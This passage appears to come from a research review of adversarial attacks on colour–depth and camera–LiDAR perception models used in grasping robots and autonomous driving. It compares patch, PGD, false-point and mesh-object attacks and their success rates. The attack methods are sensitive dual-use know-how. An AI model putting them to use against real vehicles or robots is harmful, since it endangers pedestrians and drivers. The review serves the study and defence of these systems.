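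CKA = ⟨*K*, *M*⟩ / √(⟨*K*, *K*⟩ × ⟨*M*, *M*⟩)

where ⟨*K*, *M*⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds up the products. The result is 1 if the two layers arrange the images in the same way, even if one arrangement is a rotated or uniformly enlarged version of the other. It is 0 if the tables are unrelated. As a small example, suppose each layer has one neuron and the test images show two mugs and a ball. If the first layer outputs 1, 1 and −2 and the second outputs 2, 0 and −2, the linear version of CKA is 0.75.

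In the depth branch, long runs of layers tended to have similar representations, as measured by CKA, a pattern known as block structure. The layers of the colour branch differed more from one another. Zheng and colleagues conjecture that depth images contain less to learn, so the later layers are largely redundant and the network learns a smoother function, whose output changes less when the input changes slightly. They take dissimilar layers as a sign of a more complicated function that is more vulnerable to adversarial inputs.

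The claim about redundancy has some independent support. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* found that simple classifiers trained on the features of successive layers in a very deep network stopped improving in accuracy less than halfway through the network. The inference that redundant layers make a network robust is much weaker. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things* (2020), the work on block structure that Zheng and colleagues cite, found that each layer inside a block still computes a nonlinear transformation of its input, so high similarity between layers doesn't show that the network as a whole computes a simple function.

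Block structure also has a rival explanation. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022) describes it as a feature of networks that are large relative to their training set, where one dominant direction of variation passes through many layers almost unchanged. A ResNet-18 trained on fairly uniform depth images might develop block structure for this reason, whether or not it was robust.

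CKA can be misleading. According to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), researchers started with two identical sets of features and reduced the CKA between them almost to zero by moving the features of a single image in one set, which left the classes as easy to separate as before. They could also give several layers almost any CKA values they chose while hardly changing what the network did.

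The best evidence against the explanation comes from colour-only classifiers. In *No Free Efficiency*, Liu, Sakuma and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of ResNet-18 networks, one on a small set of the most useful images and the other on a larger set of the least useful ones. They chose the set sizes so that both networks had nearly the same accuracy, about 48% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images. The network trained on the most useful images had more similar late layers, so by the conjecture it should have been more robust, but it was less robust. On average, it classified the image correctly at 1.33 of the steps in a PGD attack, compared with 3.85 for the other network. On a second collection, TinyImageNet, the figures were 10.46 and 20.89.

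Liu and colleagues matched the accuracy of their networks, which Zheng and colleagues could not do. RCFusion's two branches differ in input, accuracy and layer similarity, so any of these could account for the difference in robustness. The networks in *No Free Efficiency* also differ in their training images, so that experiment doesn't prove that similar layers cause fragility either. It does show that similar layers don't always make a network robust. Zheng and colleagues found a correlation in one model on two datasets. To test whether layer similarity affects robustness, someone would have to train depth networks with equal accuracy but different degrees of layer similarity, and attack each of them.

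### Grasping, tracking and the missing time-of-flight tests

Results from robot grasping differ from the earlier ones on which input is weaker. A grasping network scores every pixel on how well the object could be gripped there. Xie and colleagues, whose protective pattern keeps a gripper away from human hands, optimised a colour patch and a depth patch together against five such networks. The paper's success score for the patches ranged from 70.1% to 97.2% on the Cornell Grasp Dataset, which shows single objects, and from 85.7% to 97.6% on OCID.

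They also tested the pattern on a robot arm, using software to insert it into the live camera frames wherever a hand appeared. In each of 25 trials, the robot had to turn away when the hand approached an object, return when it left, and turn away again when it came back. The robot did this 21 times with the original pattern and 23 times with a version that the software refined to fit the hand. Because the frames come from inside the robot's own system, these trials demonstrate the effect of a joint digital perturbation without establishing whether an outsider could achieve it with a printed pattern.

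Xie and colleagues state that grasping networks are more sensitive to depth than to colour, because a grip depends on the object's shape. This is plausible, and would mean that Zheng and colleagues' result is specific to object recognition rather than a general property of depth, but the evidence is weak. Xie and colleagues measure sensitivity by the length of the gradient, and divide the colour gradient's length by three because colour has three channels. If all four channels had gradients of equal length, the combined colour gradient would be √3 times as long as each channel's, and dividing it by three would make depth look about 1.7 times as sensitive as colour. The paper reports the ratio only after a correction meant to bring it close to 1, so the size of the original imbalance is unknown.

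The correction multiplies the colour gradient by the measured ratio. It slightly raised the success score on two networks (from 90.6% to 93.1% and from 91.5% to 93.0%) but slightly lowered it on a third, which was designed for colour images (from 88.4% to 85.3%). Xie and colleagues extended a colour-only method that uses the sign of the gradient. Multiplying the gradient by a positive number doesn't change its sign, so the correction can only matter if the new method also uses the gradient's size.

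Other attacks on grasping target a single input. According to *AdvGrasp* (2025), Alharthi and Brandão fooled networks that rate grasps, either by changing the intensity of one pixel or by placing a barely visible ball in the scene. *AdvGrasp* argues that a wrong score does not necessarily mean a failed grasp, since grasping also depends on forces and friction.

For tracking, the closest attack is *Adversarial Attack for RGB-Event based Visual Object Tracking* (2025), which targets trackers that combine an ordinary camera with an event camera, a sensor that records changes in brightness instead of full pictures. When the tracker receives the events as pictures, the attack combines the gradients of both inputs to produce a shared perturbation. When the tracker receives them as points in space and time, the attack first alters the colour frame and then uses PGD to move the event points. The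 second version resembles an attack on colour images and point clouds, but an event camera does not measure distance.

No one seems to have published comparable gradient attacks on models that use colour and depth for tracking, segmentation (labelling every pixel) or salient-object detection (finding the most prominent object). Zheng and colleagues cite a related study of segmentation with colour and thermal images, in which attacking one input at a time was enough to defeat the fused model.

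No published gradient attack appears to target a model that fuses colour with depth from a time-of-flight (ToF) camera. The closest work, *MToFNet* (2021), uses colour and ToF data from a phone to distinguish real objects from pictures on a display, a kind of deception that involves no gradients. Researchers have attacked camera–LiDAR detectors many times. LiDAR is also a ToF sensor, but those models handle sparse outdoor scans. The RealSense D435 on Xie and colleagues' robot gets its depth from stereo rather than ToF.

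Some of Zheng and colleagues' results might carry over to ToF cameras, since the depth branch receives only a surface-normal image and no direct information about the sensor. The perturbation budget needed might differ, because a network trained on ToF data learns from that sensor's typical noise and holes, which could make it more or less sensitive to small ripples in depth.

### When depth comes from the camera image

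Some systems have no separate depth sensor and estimate depth from the camera picture with a second network. A fused model then receives the picture *x* and an estimated depth map *D*(*x*). An attacker changes only *x*, but both inputs change. The gradient of the loss has two parts:

∇*L* = ∂*L*/∂*x* + (∂*D*/∂*x*)ᵀ · ∂*L*/∂*d*

The gradient of the loss with respect to the picture is the sum of two terms. The first is the picture's direct effect on the loss. The second is its effect through depth, which is the product of ∂*L*/∂*d*, how the loss responds to the depth map, and ∂*D*/∂*x*, how the estimated depth responds to the picture. One backward pass through both networks computes the sum, so an attack on the camera input alone becomes a joint attack on colour and depth without extra computation.

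The invented detector from the earlier worked example scores a car as 3*c* + 0.4*d* − *cd*, where *c* is brightness and *d* is depth, and misses the car if the score is below 1.36. With an independent depth sensor, darkening the car by the full budget of 0.03 lowered the score only to 1.370. Suppose instead that each 0.01 of darkening also makes the depth network place the car 5 centimetres farther away. The same darkening then gives *c* = 0.57 and *d* = 2.15, which lowers the score to 1.345, so the detector misses the car.

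The depth in this example changes by 15 centimetres, more than the 10 centimetres that the joint attack's depth budget allowed. The attacker is limited only in how much the picture can change, and the depth network determines how far a faint change in colour shifts the car's estimated depth. Zhang and colleagues, for example, shifted a car's estimated depth from 20 metres to 80 and raised the average error over whole images to as much as ten times its normal value.

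One study optimised a single universal perturbation against two networks, one estimating depth and the other segmenting the scene. At each step, it normalised the two gradients separately and added them with fixed weights so that neither network dominated. The resulting perturbation damaged depth estimates more than one optimised against the depth network alone. Attacking segmentation and depth estimation together therefore need not involve a trade-off, although the two networks worked separately and no fused model combined their outputs.

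The two tasks can also share a network. Many recent systems take their features from DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, and add a small final stage for each task. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) perturbs images to disrupt attention inside the shared network, regardless of the task. The attack reduced classification accuracy to 0% and significantly increased the error in estimated depth.

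Physical changes to the camera can also alter both the image and the depth estimated from it. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Optical Lens Attack on Deep Learning Based Monocular Depth Estimation*, put an extra lens in front of a camera. An object's size in the picture is inversely proportional to its distance, so a lens that shrinks a car makes it seem farther away. Lenses that shrank objects caused an average depth error of 11.48%, and lenses that enlarged them caused 29.84%. For a car at 30 metres, these would be errors of about 3.4 and 9 metres. A fused model would receive a smaller picture of the car and a larger distance, which would be consistent with each other.

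*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) studied small scratches on a lens or its cover, which turn bright lights into streaks. On nuScenes images, the streaks made vehicles appear up to 32% closer or 36% farther away and shifted the position estimates of camera-only 3D detectors. Neither the lens attack nor the scratch attack uses gradients, so a gradient attack using the same physical methods might do better. The paper also cites attacks that alter the scene, including printed patches that caused average depth errors above 6 metres and textures covering a whole vehicle that caused errors above 10 metres.

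Stereo depth has a similar weakness, because a repeating pattern can be matched well between the left and right pictures in several ways. In the earlier example of a car at 30 metres with a disparity of 16.7 pixels, a pattern that repeats every 8 pixels would match almost as well at 8.7 pixels, which corresponds to 58 metres.

A simple repeating pattern has little effect when it covers only a small patch. Xing and colleagues found that RAFT-Stereo, a modern stereo network, estimated the distance to such a patch as 7.1 metres when it was actually 7. Adding gaps between the repeats in both directions increased the estimate to 14.1 metres. They then used gradients to optimise the pattern towards a disparity of zero, which means infinite distance. They measured the share of the patch that the network placed several times too far away. On KITTI images, with a transformer-based stereo network,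 this share was 92.4% for the optimised pattern and 4.6% for a repeating pattern from an earlier attack. The earlier pattern was meant to cover the whole image, so the comparison favours the new one.

Printed versions of the patch caused smaller errors, which Xing and colleagues attribute to changing light and to taking the left and right pictures one after the other. The patch also disturbed the depth maps of an Intel RealSense D435i, though they show this with example images and don't report an average error. The RealSense computes depth from its own pair of infrared cameras, not from its colour camera. Fusion models that take colour and depth from separate hardware can therefore still receive related errors in both inputs if both devices depend on the pattern of a surface.

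A ToF sensor uses its own light instead, so the colour image does not affect the depth calculation and ∂*D*/∂*x* is zero. A scratch on the colour camera's lens does not change the measured distance, and a repeating print cannot cause a false match. Dark ink can still cause noise or holes, but an attacker can control these errors far less than a depth network's output. To make a car at 20 metres appear to be at 80 in both inputs, the attacker would also have to interfere with the sensor's light.

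This independence ends if software later uses the colour picture to improve the ToF depth map. *MToFNet* mentions a network that aligns and refines a phone's ToF depth together with its colour image. Wherever the refined depth depends on colour, ∂*D*/∂*x* is no longer zero, and an attacker can again alter some of the depth input by changing the picture. Preventing this completely would not have protected RCFusion, whose accuracy fell to zero under the colour attack even though its depth input was unaltered.

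## Attacks on one sensor of a camera–LiDAR detector

RCFusion relied mostly on colour, so its defeat by a colour attack is unsurprising. Detectors for cars should be harder to attack through the camera, because LiDAR contributes more than the camera to locating objects in space. Clean depth data should therefore protect these detectors against an altered picture if it can protect any fusion model.

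### Altered pictures and AVOD

In an early test, Park and colleagues attacked AVOD by changing only the camera images. They avoided cascaded pipelines such as Frustum PointNets, where fooling the image detector is enough to fool the whole system. Before the attack, AVOD detected 10,920 vehicles and 7,585 pedestrians and cyclists in 3,000 KITTI samples. The attack hid 94.17% of the vehicles and 97.11% of the pedestrians and cyclists. Another version, which makes AVOD detect objects that aren't there, succeeded in 89.1% of trials for vehicles and 91.33% for pedestrians and cyclists.

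Because this attack penalises distortion instead of capping it, a car that is hard to hide can receive a larger perturbation.

A single universal patch, resized to fit each vehicle, hid 64.03% of the vehicles from the detector. Patches of random noise in the same places hid none, so the effect comes from the pattern and not from covering part of the car. However, Park and colleagues ran the procedure on KITTI's validation set and mention no separate group of unseen vehicles, so the patch might do worse on new ones.

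They also retrained AVOD in four ways and repeated both attacks on vehicles. Two versions use MaxSSN, a training loss meant to limit the harm from noise in any one sensor. One of these also adds a fusion layer called LEL for the same purpose.

| Version of AVOD | Success at hiding vehicles | Success at inventing vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94% | 89% |
| Trained on distorted pictures | 92% | 85% |
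| MaxSSN | 87% | 81% |
| MaxSSN and LEL | 80% | 39% |
| Adversarial training | 63% | 51% |

Training on everyday distortions barely helped. Adversarial training worked best against attacks that hide cars, and the LEL layer against those that create false detections, but both lowered AVOD's accuracy on clean data. The paper doesn't report distortion sizes for the retrained models, so it is unclear whether hiding a car from them required a more visible perturbation.

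### Reliance on a sensor and vulnerability through it

Park and colleagues suspected that AVOD relied mainly on LiDAR data, even though its architecture treats the two inputs alike. They took 600 samples and paired every camera image with every LiDAR scan, producing 360,000 combinations, almost all of which joined an image and a scan from different streets. AVOD still correctly located 91% of the objects in the LiDAR scan, and only 19% of the boxes it reported matched no real object.

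The test is weaker than it sounds because many KITTI images show a road in the middle with cars along the sides, so a swapped image may still show a car in roughly the right place. Even so, a model that relied mainly on the camera is very unlikely to have scored 91%.

Replacing a detector's camera image with one of the wrong street can have little effect on its output, even though slight changes to the correct image can make it lose 94% of its vehicle detections. This is possible because swapping images measures reliance, which is how much the output depends on a sensor's data across ordinary scenes, whereas an attack measures vulnerability, which is how far the worst allowed change to that data can move the output.

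Suppose a detector adds up the evidence for a car and reports one if the total exceeds 5. In this example, the LiDAR data contributes 7 and the camera image contributes 2. An image of a different street might contribute −1, and the detector would still report the car because the total is 6. An image optimised to hide the car might contribute −4, which lowers the total to 3, so the detector misses the car. No natural image contributes −4, so neither training nor the swap test would have revealed the problem.

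*Fusion is Not Enough* makes the same point using weights. In a simple feature-level fusion model, each fused feature is a weighted sum of camera features and LiDAR features. If an attack changes a camera feature by Δ and its weight is *w*, the fused feature changes by *w* × Δ. A small weight therefore limits the harm only if Δ is small too. The perturbation budget caps the change to each pixel, but the image network can turn many tiny pixel changes into a large Δ.

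Late fusion can limit how much an attack on one sensor changes the output. If a fusion rule gives the camera branch's confidence a weight of 20%, and confidence runs from 0 to 1, then changing the image can shift the combined confidence by at most 0.2. In that design, an attack on a sensor can shift the result further when that sensor has more weight. *Fusion is Not Enough* mentions an earlier LiDAR-only attack that succeeded on Baidu Apollo, driving software that uses late fusion. The paper attributes the success to the greater weight Apollo gives to LiDAR results.

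### Random noise and optimised noise

Comparing random and optimised changes to the same pictures separates the two properties more cleanly than a swap does. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations*, tested several detectors on nuScenes, including two camera–LiDAR models, TransFusion and BEVFusion. The table gives mAP when only the pictures change. The attack is ten-step PGD, with its budget in intensity levels out of 255.

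| Pictures | BEVFormer (camera only) | TransFusion | BEVFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 37.0 | 67.2 | 68.5 |
| Random noise | 16.5 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| PGD, 1 level | 1.6 | 48.7 | 30.7 |
| PGD, 8 levels | 0.2 | 28.3 | 7.5 |

Random noise more than halved the camera-only model's score but lowered BEVFusion's by only 5 points. An optimised change of a single intensity level, too faint to see, lowered BEVFusion's score by 38 points.

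Simple arithmetic explains much of the gap. Suppose a car's score depended equally on each of the 540,000 colour values in a picture. Moving every value by one level in a random direction would typically change the score by about 735 (√540,000) times the effect of one value, because most of the effects cancel. If every value instead moved in the direction that lowers the score, the score would fall by 540,000 times that effect. Real detectors are more complicated, but robustness to noise clearly does not show that a detector is robust to an attacker.

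Both fusion models kept much more accuracy under attack than BEVFormer, so the LiDAR data does help. But with images altered by one level, each did much worse than it would have done without a camera. *Fusion is Not Enough* lists published LiDAR-only scores of 57.6 for BEVFusion and 65.5 for TransFusion. Those versions differ slightly from the ones Zhu and colleagues tested, but not enough to explain the gap.

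TransFusion's score of 28.3 may overstate its robustness. The score was 28.2 with a budget of 4 levels, so doubling the budget did no further damage. Either the attack had stalled after ten steps, or changing the camera images alone cannot lower the score further. Running the attack for more steps would show which explanation is right.

How much a model relies on a sensor does seem to matter when comparing models. BEVFusion builds its proposals (the places where an object might be) from camera and LiDAR features together, while TransFusion builds them from LiDAR features alone. Zhu and colleagues use this difference to explain why BEVFusion is more vulnerable to altered images. When they altered only the point cloud, BEVFusion held up better than TransFusion. The published scores are also consistent with BEVFusion relying more on the camera, since adding one raises its mAP by 8.8 points and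 TransFusion's by 3.4. Relying less on the camera reduced the damage from altered images, but TransFusion still lost more than half its mAP.

### Mapping the sensitive parts of a picture

A patch covers only part of a picture, so the attacker has to decide where it should go. *Fusion is Not Enough* finds the vulnerable areas by optimising a mask *M* together with a picture *p* of adversarial colours. They combine with the original picture as in an ordinary patch attack, except that the mask can take any value between 0 and 1. The optimiser changes *M* and *p* together to minimise

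*L*(adv) + *λ* × *L*(mask)

The first term is the mean squared confidence of the detected objects, and the second is the mean squared value of the mask. To keep the mask between 0 and 1, the method computes it as ½ + ½ tanh(*γm*), where *m* is an unrestricted number for each block of four pixels and *γ* sets how sharply the mask responds to *m*. The attack does not change the LiDAR data.

Minimising the first term raises the mask wherever adversarial colours lower the detector's confidence, and minimising the second lowers it everywhere. As a simplified case, suppose that setting the mask to *M* over one block reduces the first term by *g* × *M* and adds *λM*² to the second. The sum is then smallest at *M* = *g*/(2*λ*). With *λ* = 1, a block with *g* = 0.8 ends at 0.4 and a block with *g* = 0.1 ends at 0.05. After 2,000 steps, the mask shows how much each part of the picture matters to the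 attack.

This differs from the usual heatmaps of what a network attends to. Bare road is of little use for detecting pedestrians, yet a pattern on it may still disrupt a pedestrian detector. The distinction between reliance and vulnerability therefore applies to regions of an image as well as to sensors.

The paper calls a model object-sensitive if the mask's average value over objects, measured across ten scenes, is more than three times its average elsewhere, and globally sensitive otherwise. Of the six fusion models, TransFusion, DeepInteraction, UVTR and PointAugmenting were object-sensitive. The other two, both named BEVFusion, were globally sensitive. The paper labels the design by Liu and colleagues BEVFusion-MIT and the other BEVFusion-PKU.

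The threshold of three is arbitrary, but patch attacks on two models supported the maps. A small patch on the road had a negligible effect on DeepInteraction but made BEVFusion-PKU miss nearby objects. A patch on the objects was effective against both models.

The split is probably due to the network that processes the camera image. Both BEVFusion models use a Swin Transformer, whose attention mechanism passes information between distant parts of the image. Most of the others use a ResNet, which mainly combines neighbouring pixels. When the researchers retrained BEVFusion-MIT with a ResNet, the sensitive areas moved closer to the objects. This is better evidence than the comparison of six models, which differ in many ways, because only one component changed. However, the paper shows only the new map and doesn't repeat the road attack on the retrained model.

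### Patches on a vehicle and on the road

*Fusion is Not Enough* then tests an object patch, placed on one vehicle to hide only that vehicle, and a scene patch, placed on the road to hide whatever is nearby. For each, the researchers optimised the patch on the first half of the frames from a single nuScenes scene and tested it on the second half. The table gives the patched vehicle's average confidence and, for the scene patch, the mAP over seven classes, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

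| Model | Vehicle's confidence, clean | With object patch | mAP, clean | With scene patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 0.655 | 0.070 | 0.758 | 0.759 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.658 | 0.110 | 0.807 | 0.808 |
| UVTR | 0.894 | 0.189 | 0.850 | 0.862 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.734 | 0.177 | 0.724 | 0.716 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.714 | 0.219 | 0.886 | 0.553 |
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.712 | 0.168 | 0.824 | 0.353 |
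| BEVFormer (camera only) | 0.955 | 0.095 | 0.519 | 0.514 |

Across the six fusion models, the object patch lowered the average detection confidence for the vehicle from 0.728 to 0.156. Every model's average fell below 0.3, the paper's threshold for a valid detection, although single frames may have stayed above it. The mAP for other objects hardly changed. LiDAR data gave little protection, as confidence fell by 79% on average in the fusion models, compared with 90% in the camera-only BEVFormer.

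The scene patch more than halved BEVFusion-PKU's mAP and cut its average precision for pedestrians from 0.990 to 0.242. It barely affected the four object-sensitive models. Both results matched the predictions based on the maps.

On this basis, the paper recommends a ResNet as the safer choice. This advice is sensible for patches on the road, but it doesn't apply to patches on vehicles, where confidence fell by 69% and 76% in the two BEVFusion models and by between 76% and 89% in the four object-sensitive models.

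The scene patch's effect also varies more than a single mAP figure can show. In a further test on BEVFusion-PKU, the patch cut average precision for vehicles by 84%. Turning it by 5 degrees reduced that loss to under 1% but raised the loss for barriers from 49% to 90%. The loss in mAP also fell from 59% at 9 metres to 0.3% at 10 metres. The paper suggests this is because the patch looks smaller from farther away. By geometry, however, a patch lying flat on the road loses only about a quarter of its pixels over that metre, so something else is probably also involved.

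The physical test used photographs of a real scene but no LiDAR scans of it. The researchers printed a scene patch and photographed three volunteers near it with a phone, on a closed road. They replaced the front-camera images in 30 nuScenes frames with these photographs and kept the other five camera views and the LiDAR scans. The volunteers stood roughly where pedestrians had stood in the original recording. BEVFusion-PKU's average detection confidence for the volunteers was 0.672 without the patch and 0.217 with it.

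The test shows that the pattern still works when printed and photographed in daylight with a cheap camera. The LiDAR points came from other people on another street. This distorts the test less than it would for a solid object, because a flat print hardly changes the shape of the road, but any mismatch with the photographs could have made the volunteers easier to hide. Without the patch, the detector's confidence was 0.672, almost the same as for the original pedestrians, which suggests that the mismatch was small. The researchers also ran the attack in a driving simulator, where average precision fell from 0.457 to 0.184. They did not test a moving vehicle with both sensors running.

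### False LiDAR points above a car

When an attack changes only the LiDAR data, the camera image still shows the car. Yang and colleagues used false LiDAR points to attack MVX-Net. Their loss covers every proposal that overlaps the car by more than 10% and has a confidence above 10%. The attack lowers the confidence of all these proposals together, giving more weight to those that overlap the car most.

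The scan still contains all the real points from the car. MVX-Net projects each LiDAR point onto the image and attaches the image features at that position, so a false point above the roof gets the features of whatever is visible behind it, such as a building. The attack therefore gives the detector new pairings of depth and colour without changing any pixels.

Yang and colleagues tested the attack on 100 randomly chosen cars. Its success rate reached 99% with 200 points, and most of the rise came before 100 points. They report no control with unoptimised points, so it is hard to say how much of the effect comes from the gradient and how much from having any clutter on the roof.

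They also tested 1,016 cars at different distances and found that farther cars were easier to hide. A near car reflects more laser rays, which gives the detector more data about it. By geometry, the back of a car at 40 metres catches about a sixteenth as many rays as at 10 metres, so the same number of false points makes up a much larger share of that data.

Unlike false LiDAR points, camera patches are more effective at close range. In the simulator tests of *Fusion is Not Enough*, the smallest object patch lowered DeepInteraction's confidence by 79% at 5 metres and by 4% at 15 metres. A defence tested only on nearby cars could therefore look strong against false LiDAR points and weak against patches.

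In a third test, on 950 cars, the attack worked better the closer a car was to straight ahead. Yang and colleagues do not explain why. The groups at the edges had only 73 and 94 cars.

A different LiDAR-only experiment had almost no success. In *Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection*, Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues (2021) simulated an object on a car's roof and optimised its shape or its colours over the whole KITTI training set. When they put the object into the LiDAR data alone, it hid 5.91% of cars from EPNet, a feature-level fusion model. A plain grey sphere hid 5.45%, so optimising the shape added only 0.46 percentage points. When they put the object into the camera image alone, with optimised colours, it hid 48.64%.

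On Frustum PointNets, the shape alone hid 34.24% of cars and the colours alone hid 42.8%. The plain sphere already hid 24.39%, probably because the depth stage had learned from points that contained a car and little else. A control therefore matters for any attack that adds points.

### Comparing the attacks

The success rates of 6% on EPNet and 99% on MVX-Net don't show that EPNet is more robust, because the attacks had different constraints. Yang and colleagues placed up to 200 separate points for one car at a time, while Abdelfattah and colleagues needed one solid shape to work on every car. The table lists such differences for the main experiments, including the adversarial traffic cone of Cui and colleagues. All of these attacks are white-box.

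| Attack | What the attacker may change | What one perturbation must cover | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, pixel changes | Any pixel, with a penalty but no cap | One picture | Detector no longer reports the object |
| Zhu and colleagues, PGD | Every pixel, by up to 8 levels | One frame | Fall in mAP |
| *Fusion is Not Enough* | All colours inside a patch | One vehicle or place in one scene | Fall in confidence or mAP |
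| Yang and colleagues | Up to 200 added LiDAR points | One car in one scan | Detector no longer reports the car |
| Abdelfattah and colleagues | Colours or shape of an object on the roof | All cars in the dataset | No box overlaps the car by over 70% |
| Cui and colleagues | Colours or shape of a traffic cone | Many placements in many scenes | Confidence falls below 0.3 |

The definition of a successful attack can by itself change the results. Frustum PointNets is designed on the assumption that every frustum contains a car, so it rarely fails to output a box for one. Many of the cars that Abdelfattah and colleagues count as hidden probably still had a badly placed box. Under the rule that Yang and colleagues use, some of those trials would have counted as failed attacks.

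The range of inputs a perturbation must work on seems to matter even more. Zhu and colleagues tested this on BEVFusion with patches covering about 5% of each object. Patches made separately for each object in each frame cut mAP from 68.5 to 39.1. mAP fell to 54.9 when each object's patch had to work for a whole driving sequence, and only to 64.3 when one patch had to work for each object class across the entire dataset. The three attacks also used different optimisation settings, so the differences in mAP measure this effect only approximately, but the trend is strong. It is consistent with the gap in AVOD between changes made for one image (94%) and the universal patch (64%).

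The same factor may explain why Liu and colleagues' BEVFusion looks fragile in one camera-only test and fairly robust in another. An object patch made for one vehicle in one scene lowered BEVFusion's confidence by 69%. Cui and colleagues optimised only the colours of their cone, for use in many scenes. Their attack lowered BEVFusion's confidence by 17% and hid the cone in 23% of placements. The same kind of attack on DeepInteraction worked every time, so a universal perturbation is not always weak.

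Two of the studies disagree about whether TransFusion or BEVFusion is more robust. Zhu and colleagues found TransFusion much more robust to altered images, including patches on objects. In *Fusion is Not Enough*, the object patch harmed TransFusion the most of the six models and BEVFusion-MIT the least. The studies may disagree because their attacks optimise different losses. The patches in *Fusion is Not Enough* only lower the target's confidence, while Zhu and colleagues maximise the training loss, which also rewards misplaced and invented boxes. They saw many false objects when they attacked BEVFormer this way. A model can be good at detecting real cars but bad at rejecting false ones, or the reverse. The object patch result also comes from one vehicle in one scene, so the ranking could change with another vehicle.

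There is no general answer to which sensor is weaker. Two detectors differed widely in single-sensor tests by Cui and colleagues. BEVFusion's confidence in the cone fell from 0.443 to 0.372 with the altered camera image and to 0.241 with the altered LiDAR data. DeepInteraction's fell from 0.543 to 0.049 with the altered image and to 0.366 with the altered LiDAR data. The researchers changed only the front camera's current image but every LiDAR sweep the detectors use, including nine or ten earlier ones, which may favour the LiDAR attack. They also did not re-optimise the cone for each test, so an attack designed for a single sensor could do more damage.

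These results, from November 2026, are among the newest, but both detectors date from 2022. Newer attacks are moving away from white-box access. *Agent-OBJ* (2026) designs adversarial objects using only the confidence values that detectors return, and reports that the objects transfer between detectors. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark of simulated LiDAR attacks, cites experiments in which lasers added thousands of points per frame without any knowledge of the model. A budget of 200 points is modest by comparison, but the gradient attack on MVX-Net needs each point at a calculated distance, which is a much stricter requirement than adding many points.

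## Adversarial objects that change both camera and LiDAR readings

A solid object appears in both the camera image and the LiDAR scan, so an attacker who controls its shape and colours can perturb both inputs at once. Both perturbations also put the object in the same place, which may help it get past a defence that checks for disagreement between sensors. However, the attacker cannot set each pixel and each LiDAR point separately. The object that Abdelfattah and colleagues simulated on car roofs has 162 corner points, each with three coordinates and three colour values. These 972 numbers determine everything the attack changes in both inputs, whereas a digital attack on one BEVFusion camera image can adjust 540,000 numbers.

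### One object, two renderings

Most studies describe the object as a mesh, a surface of flat triangles joined at their corners. The attack program computes from this mesh what each sensor would record. For the picture, it projects the triangles onto the camera image and colours the pixels they cover. For the scan, it follows a ray in each direction that the real LiDAR measures and adds a point where the ray first hits a triangle. It inserts the new pixels and points into a recorded scene, runs the detector and computes a single loss *L*. The gradients are

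∇*L* for shape = (∂*I*/∂*v*)ᵀ · ∂*L*/∂*I* + (∂*P*/∂*v*)ᵀ · ∂*L*/∂*P*

∇*L* for colour = (∂*I*/∂*c*)ᵀ · ∂*L*/∂*I*

where *v* is the corner positions, *c* the colours, *I* the picture and *P* the LiDAR points. The shape gradient is a sum over both sensors. The colour gradient comes from the camera alone, because colour has no effect on the simulated distances. Sharing one shape has a cost. If the camera term pushes a corner to the left and the LiDAR term pushes it to the right, the two partly cancel, while separate perturbations could follow both.

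The distance along a ray to a triangle has a simple formula:

*ρ* = (*n* · *q*) / (*n* · *r*)

Here *n* is the direction the triangle faces, *q* is the position of any point on it relative to the scanner, and *r* is the direction of the ray. Moving the triangle 2 centimetres along *n* changes the distance by 2 centimetres if the ray hits it head-on, and by 4 centimetres if the ray arrives at 60 degrees to *n*.

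The formula is smooth within a triangle but not at its edge. A ray that passes a millimetre outside the object returns nothing from it, and the gradient does not show that the ray would hit a slightly larger object. Pixels at the object's outline have the same problem. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2021) softens the outline with a renderer in which each triangle also slightly affects the pixels around it. The soft counts of Cao and colleagues serve a similar purpose for detectors that sort LiDAR points into grid cells.

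The program must also work out which parts of the scene are hidden behind others. In the LiDAR scan, it compares each new point with the recorded one and discards the farther of the two. A camera image doesn't record distance, so Tu and colleagues first estimated a depth for every pixel from the image and the LiDAR points, then removed the parts of the object that lay behind something else. They left out shadows, transparency and reflective materials, which would have required a much slower simulation.

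### Limits on size and smoothness

Without further limits, the optimiser tends to produce spiky surfaces that nobody could make. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*, put the usual remedy into a general formula, which minimises the attack loss plus a weight times the roughness

*φ* = Σ ‖*v*ᵢ − (average position of the neighbours of *v*ᵢ)‖²

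A corner that sticks out 3 centimetres from a flat surface adds 9 square centimetres to this sum. Tu et al. and Abdelfattah et al. both use this penalty. Cao et al. instead penalise differences in how far neighbouring corners have moved from their original positions. The sharp rim of an ordinary traffic cone therefore adds nothing, and pushing one side outwards evenly adds to the penalty only where moved corners meet unmoved ones.

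The size limits differ much more. Tu and colleagues allowed objects up to 1.6 metres long, 1.6 metres wide and 1 metre high, and found that larger objects hid more cars. Abdelfattah and colleagues allowed 80 centimetres in each direction for one detector, and 120 by 120 by 80 centimetres for another. Neither study limited how much the colour could change. Cao and colleagues started from a normal object and let each corner move at most 2 centimetres along each axis, which keeps the object recognisable. The three studies therefore measured success rates under very different amounts of change.

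### Hiding an object by shape alone

Cao and colleagues tested their 2021 attack, MSF-ADV (MSF stands for "multi-sensor fusion"), on perception networks from two open-source driving systems, Baidu Apollo and Autoware.AI. Both systems use late fusion, with fixed rules that match the camera network's detections to the LiDAR network's. These rules have no useful gradient, so the loss adds the two networks' confidence in the object. An attack counted as successful only if both networks missed the object, in which case no rule for combining their outputs could recover it.

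The experiments paired each of two LiDAR networks with each of two camera networks and tested a traffic cone, a bench and a toy car. Each object was optimised separately for each of 100 KITTI scenes, with its colours fixed. The cone and the bench evaded both the LiDAR and the camera network in every scene, and the toy car did so in 91% to 97% of scenes, depending on the pair of networks.

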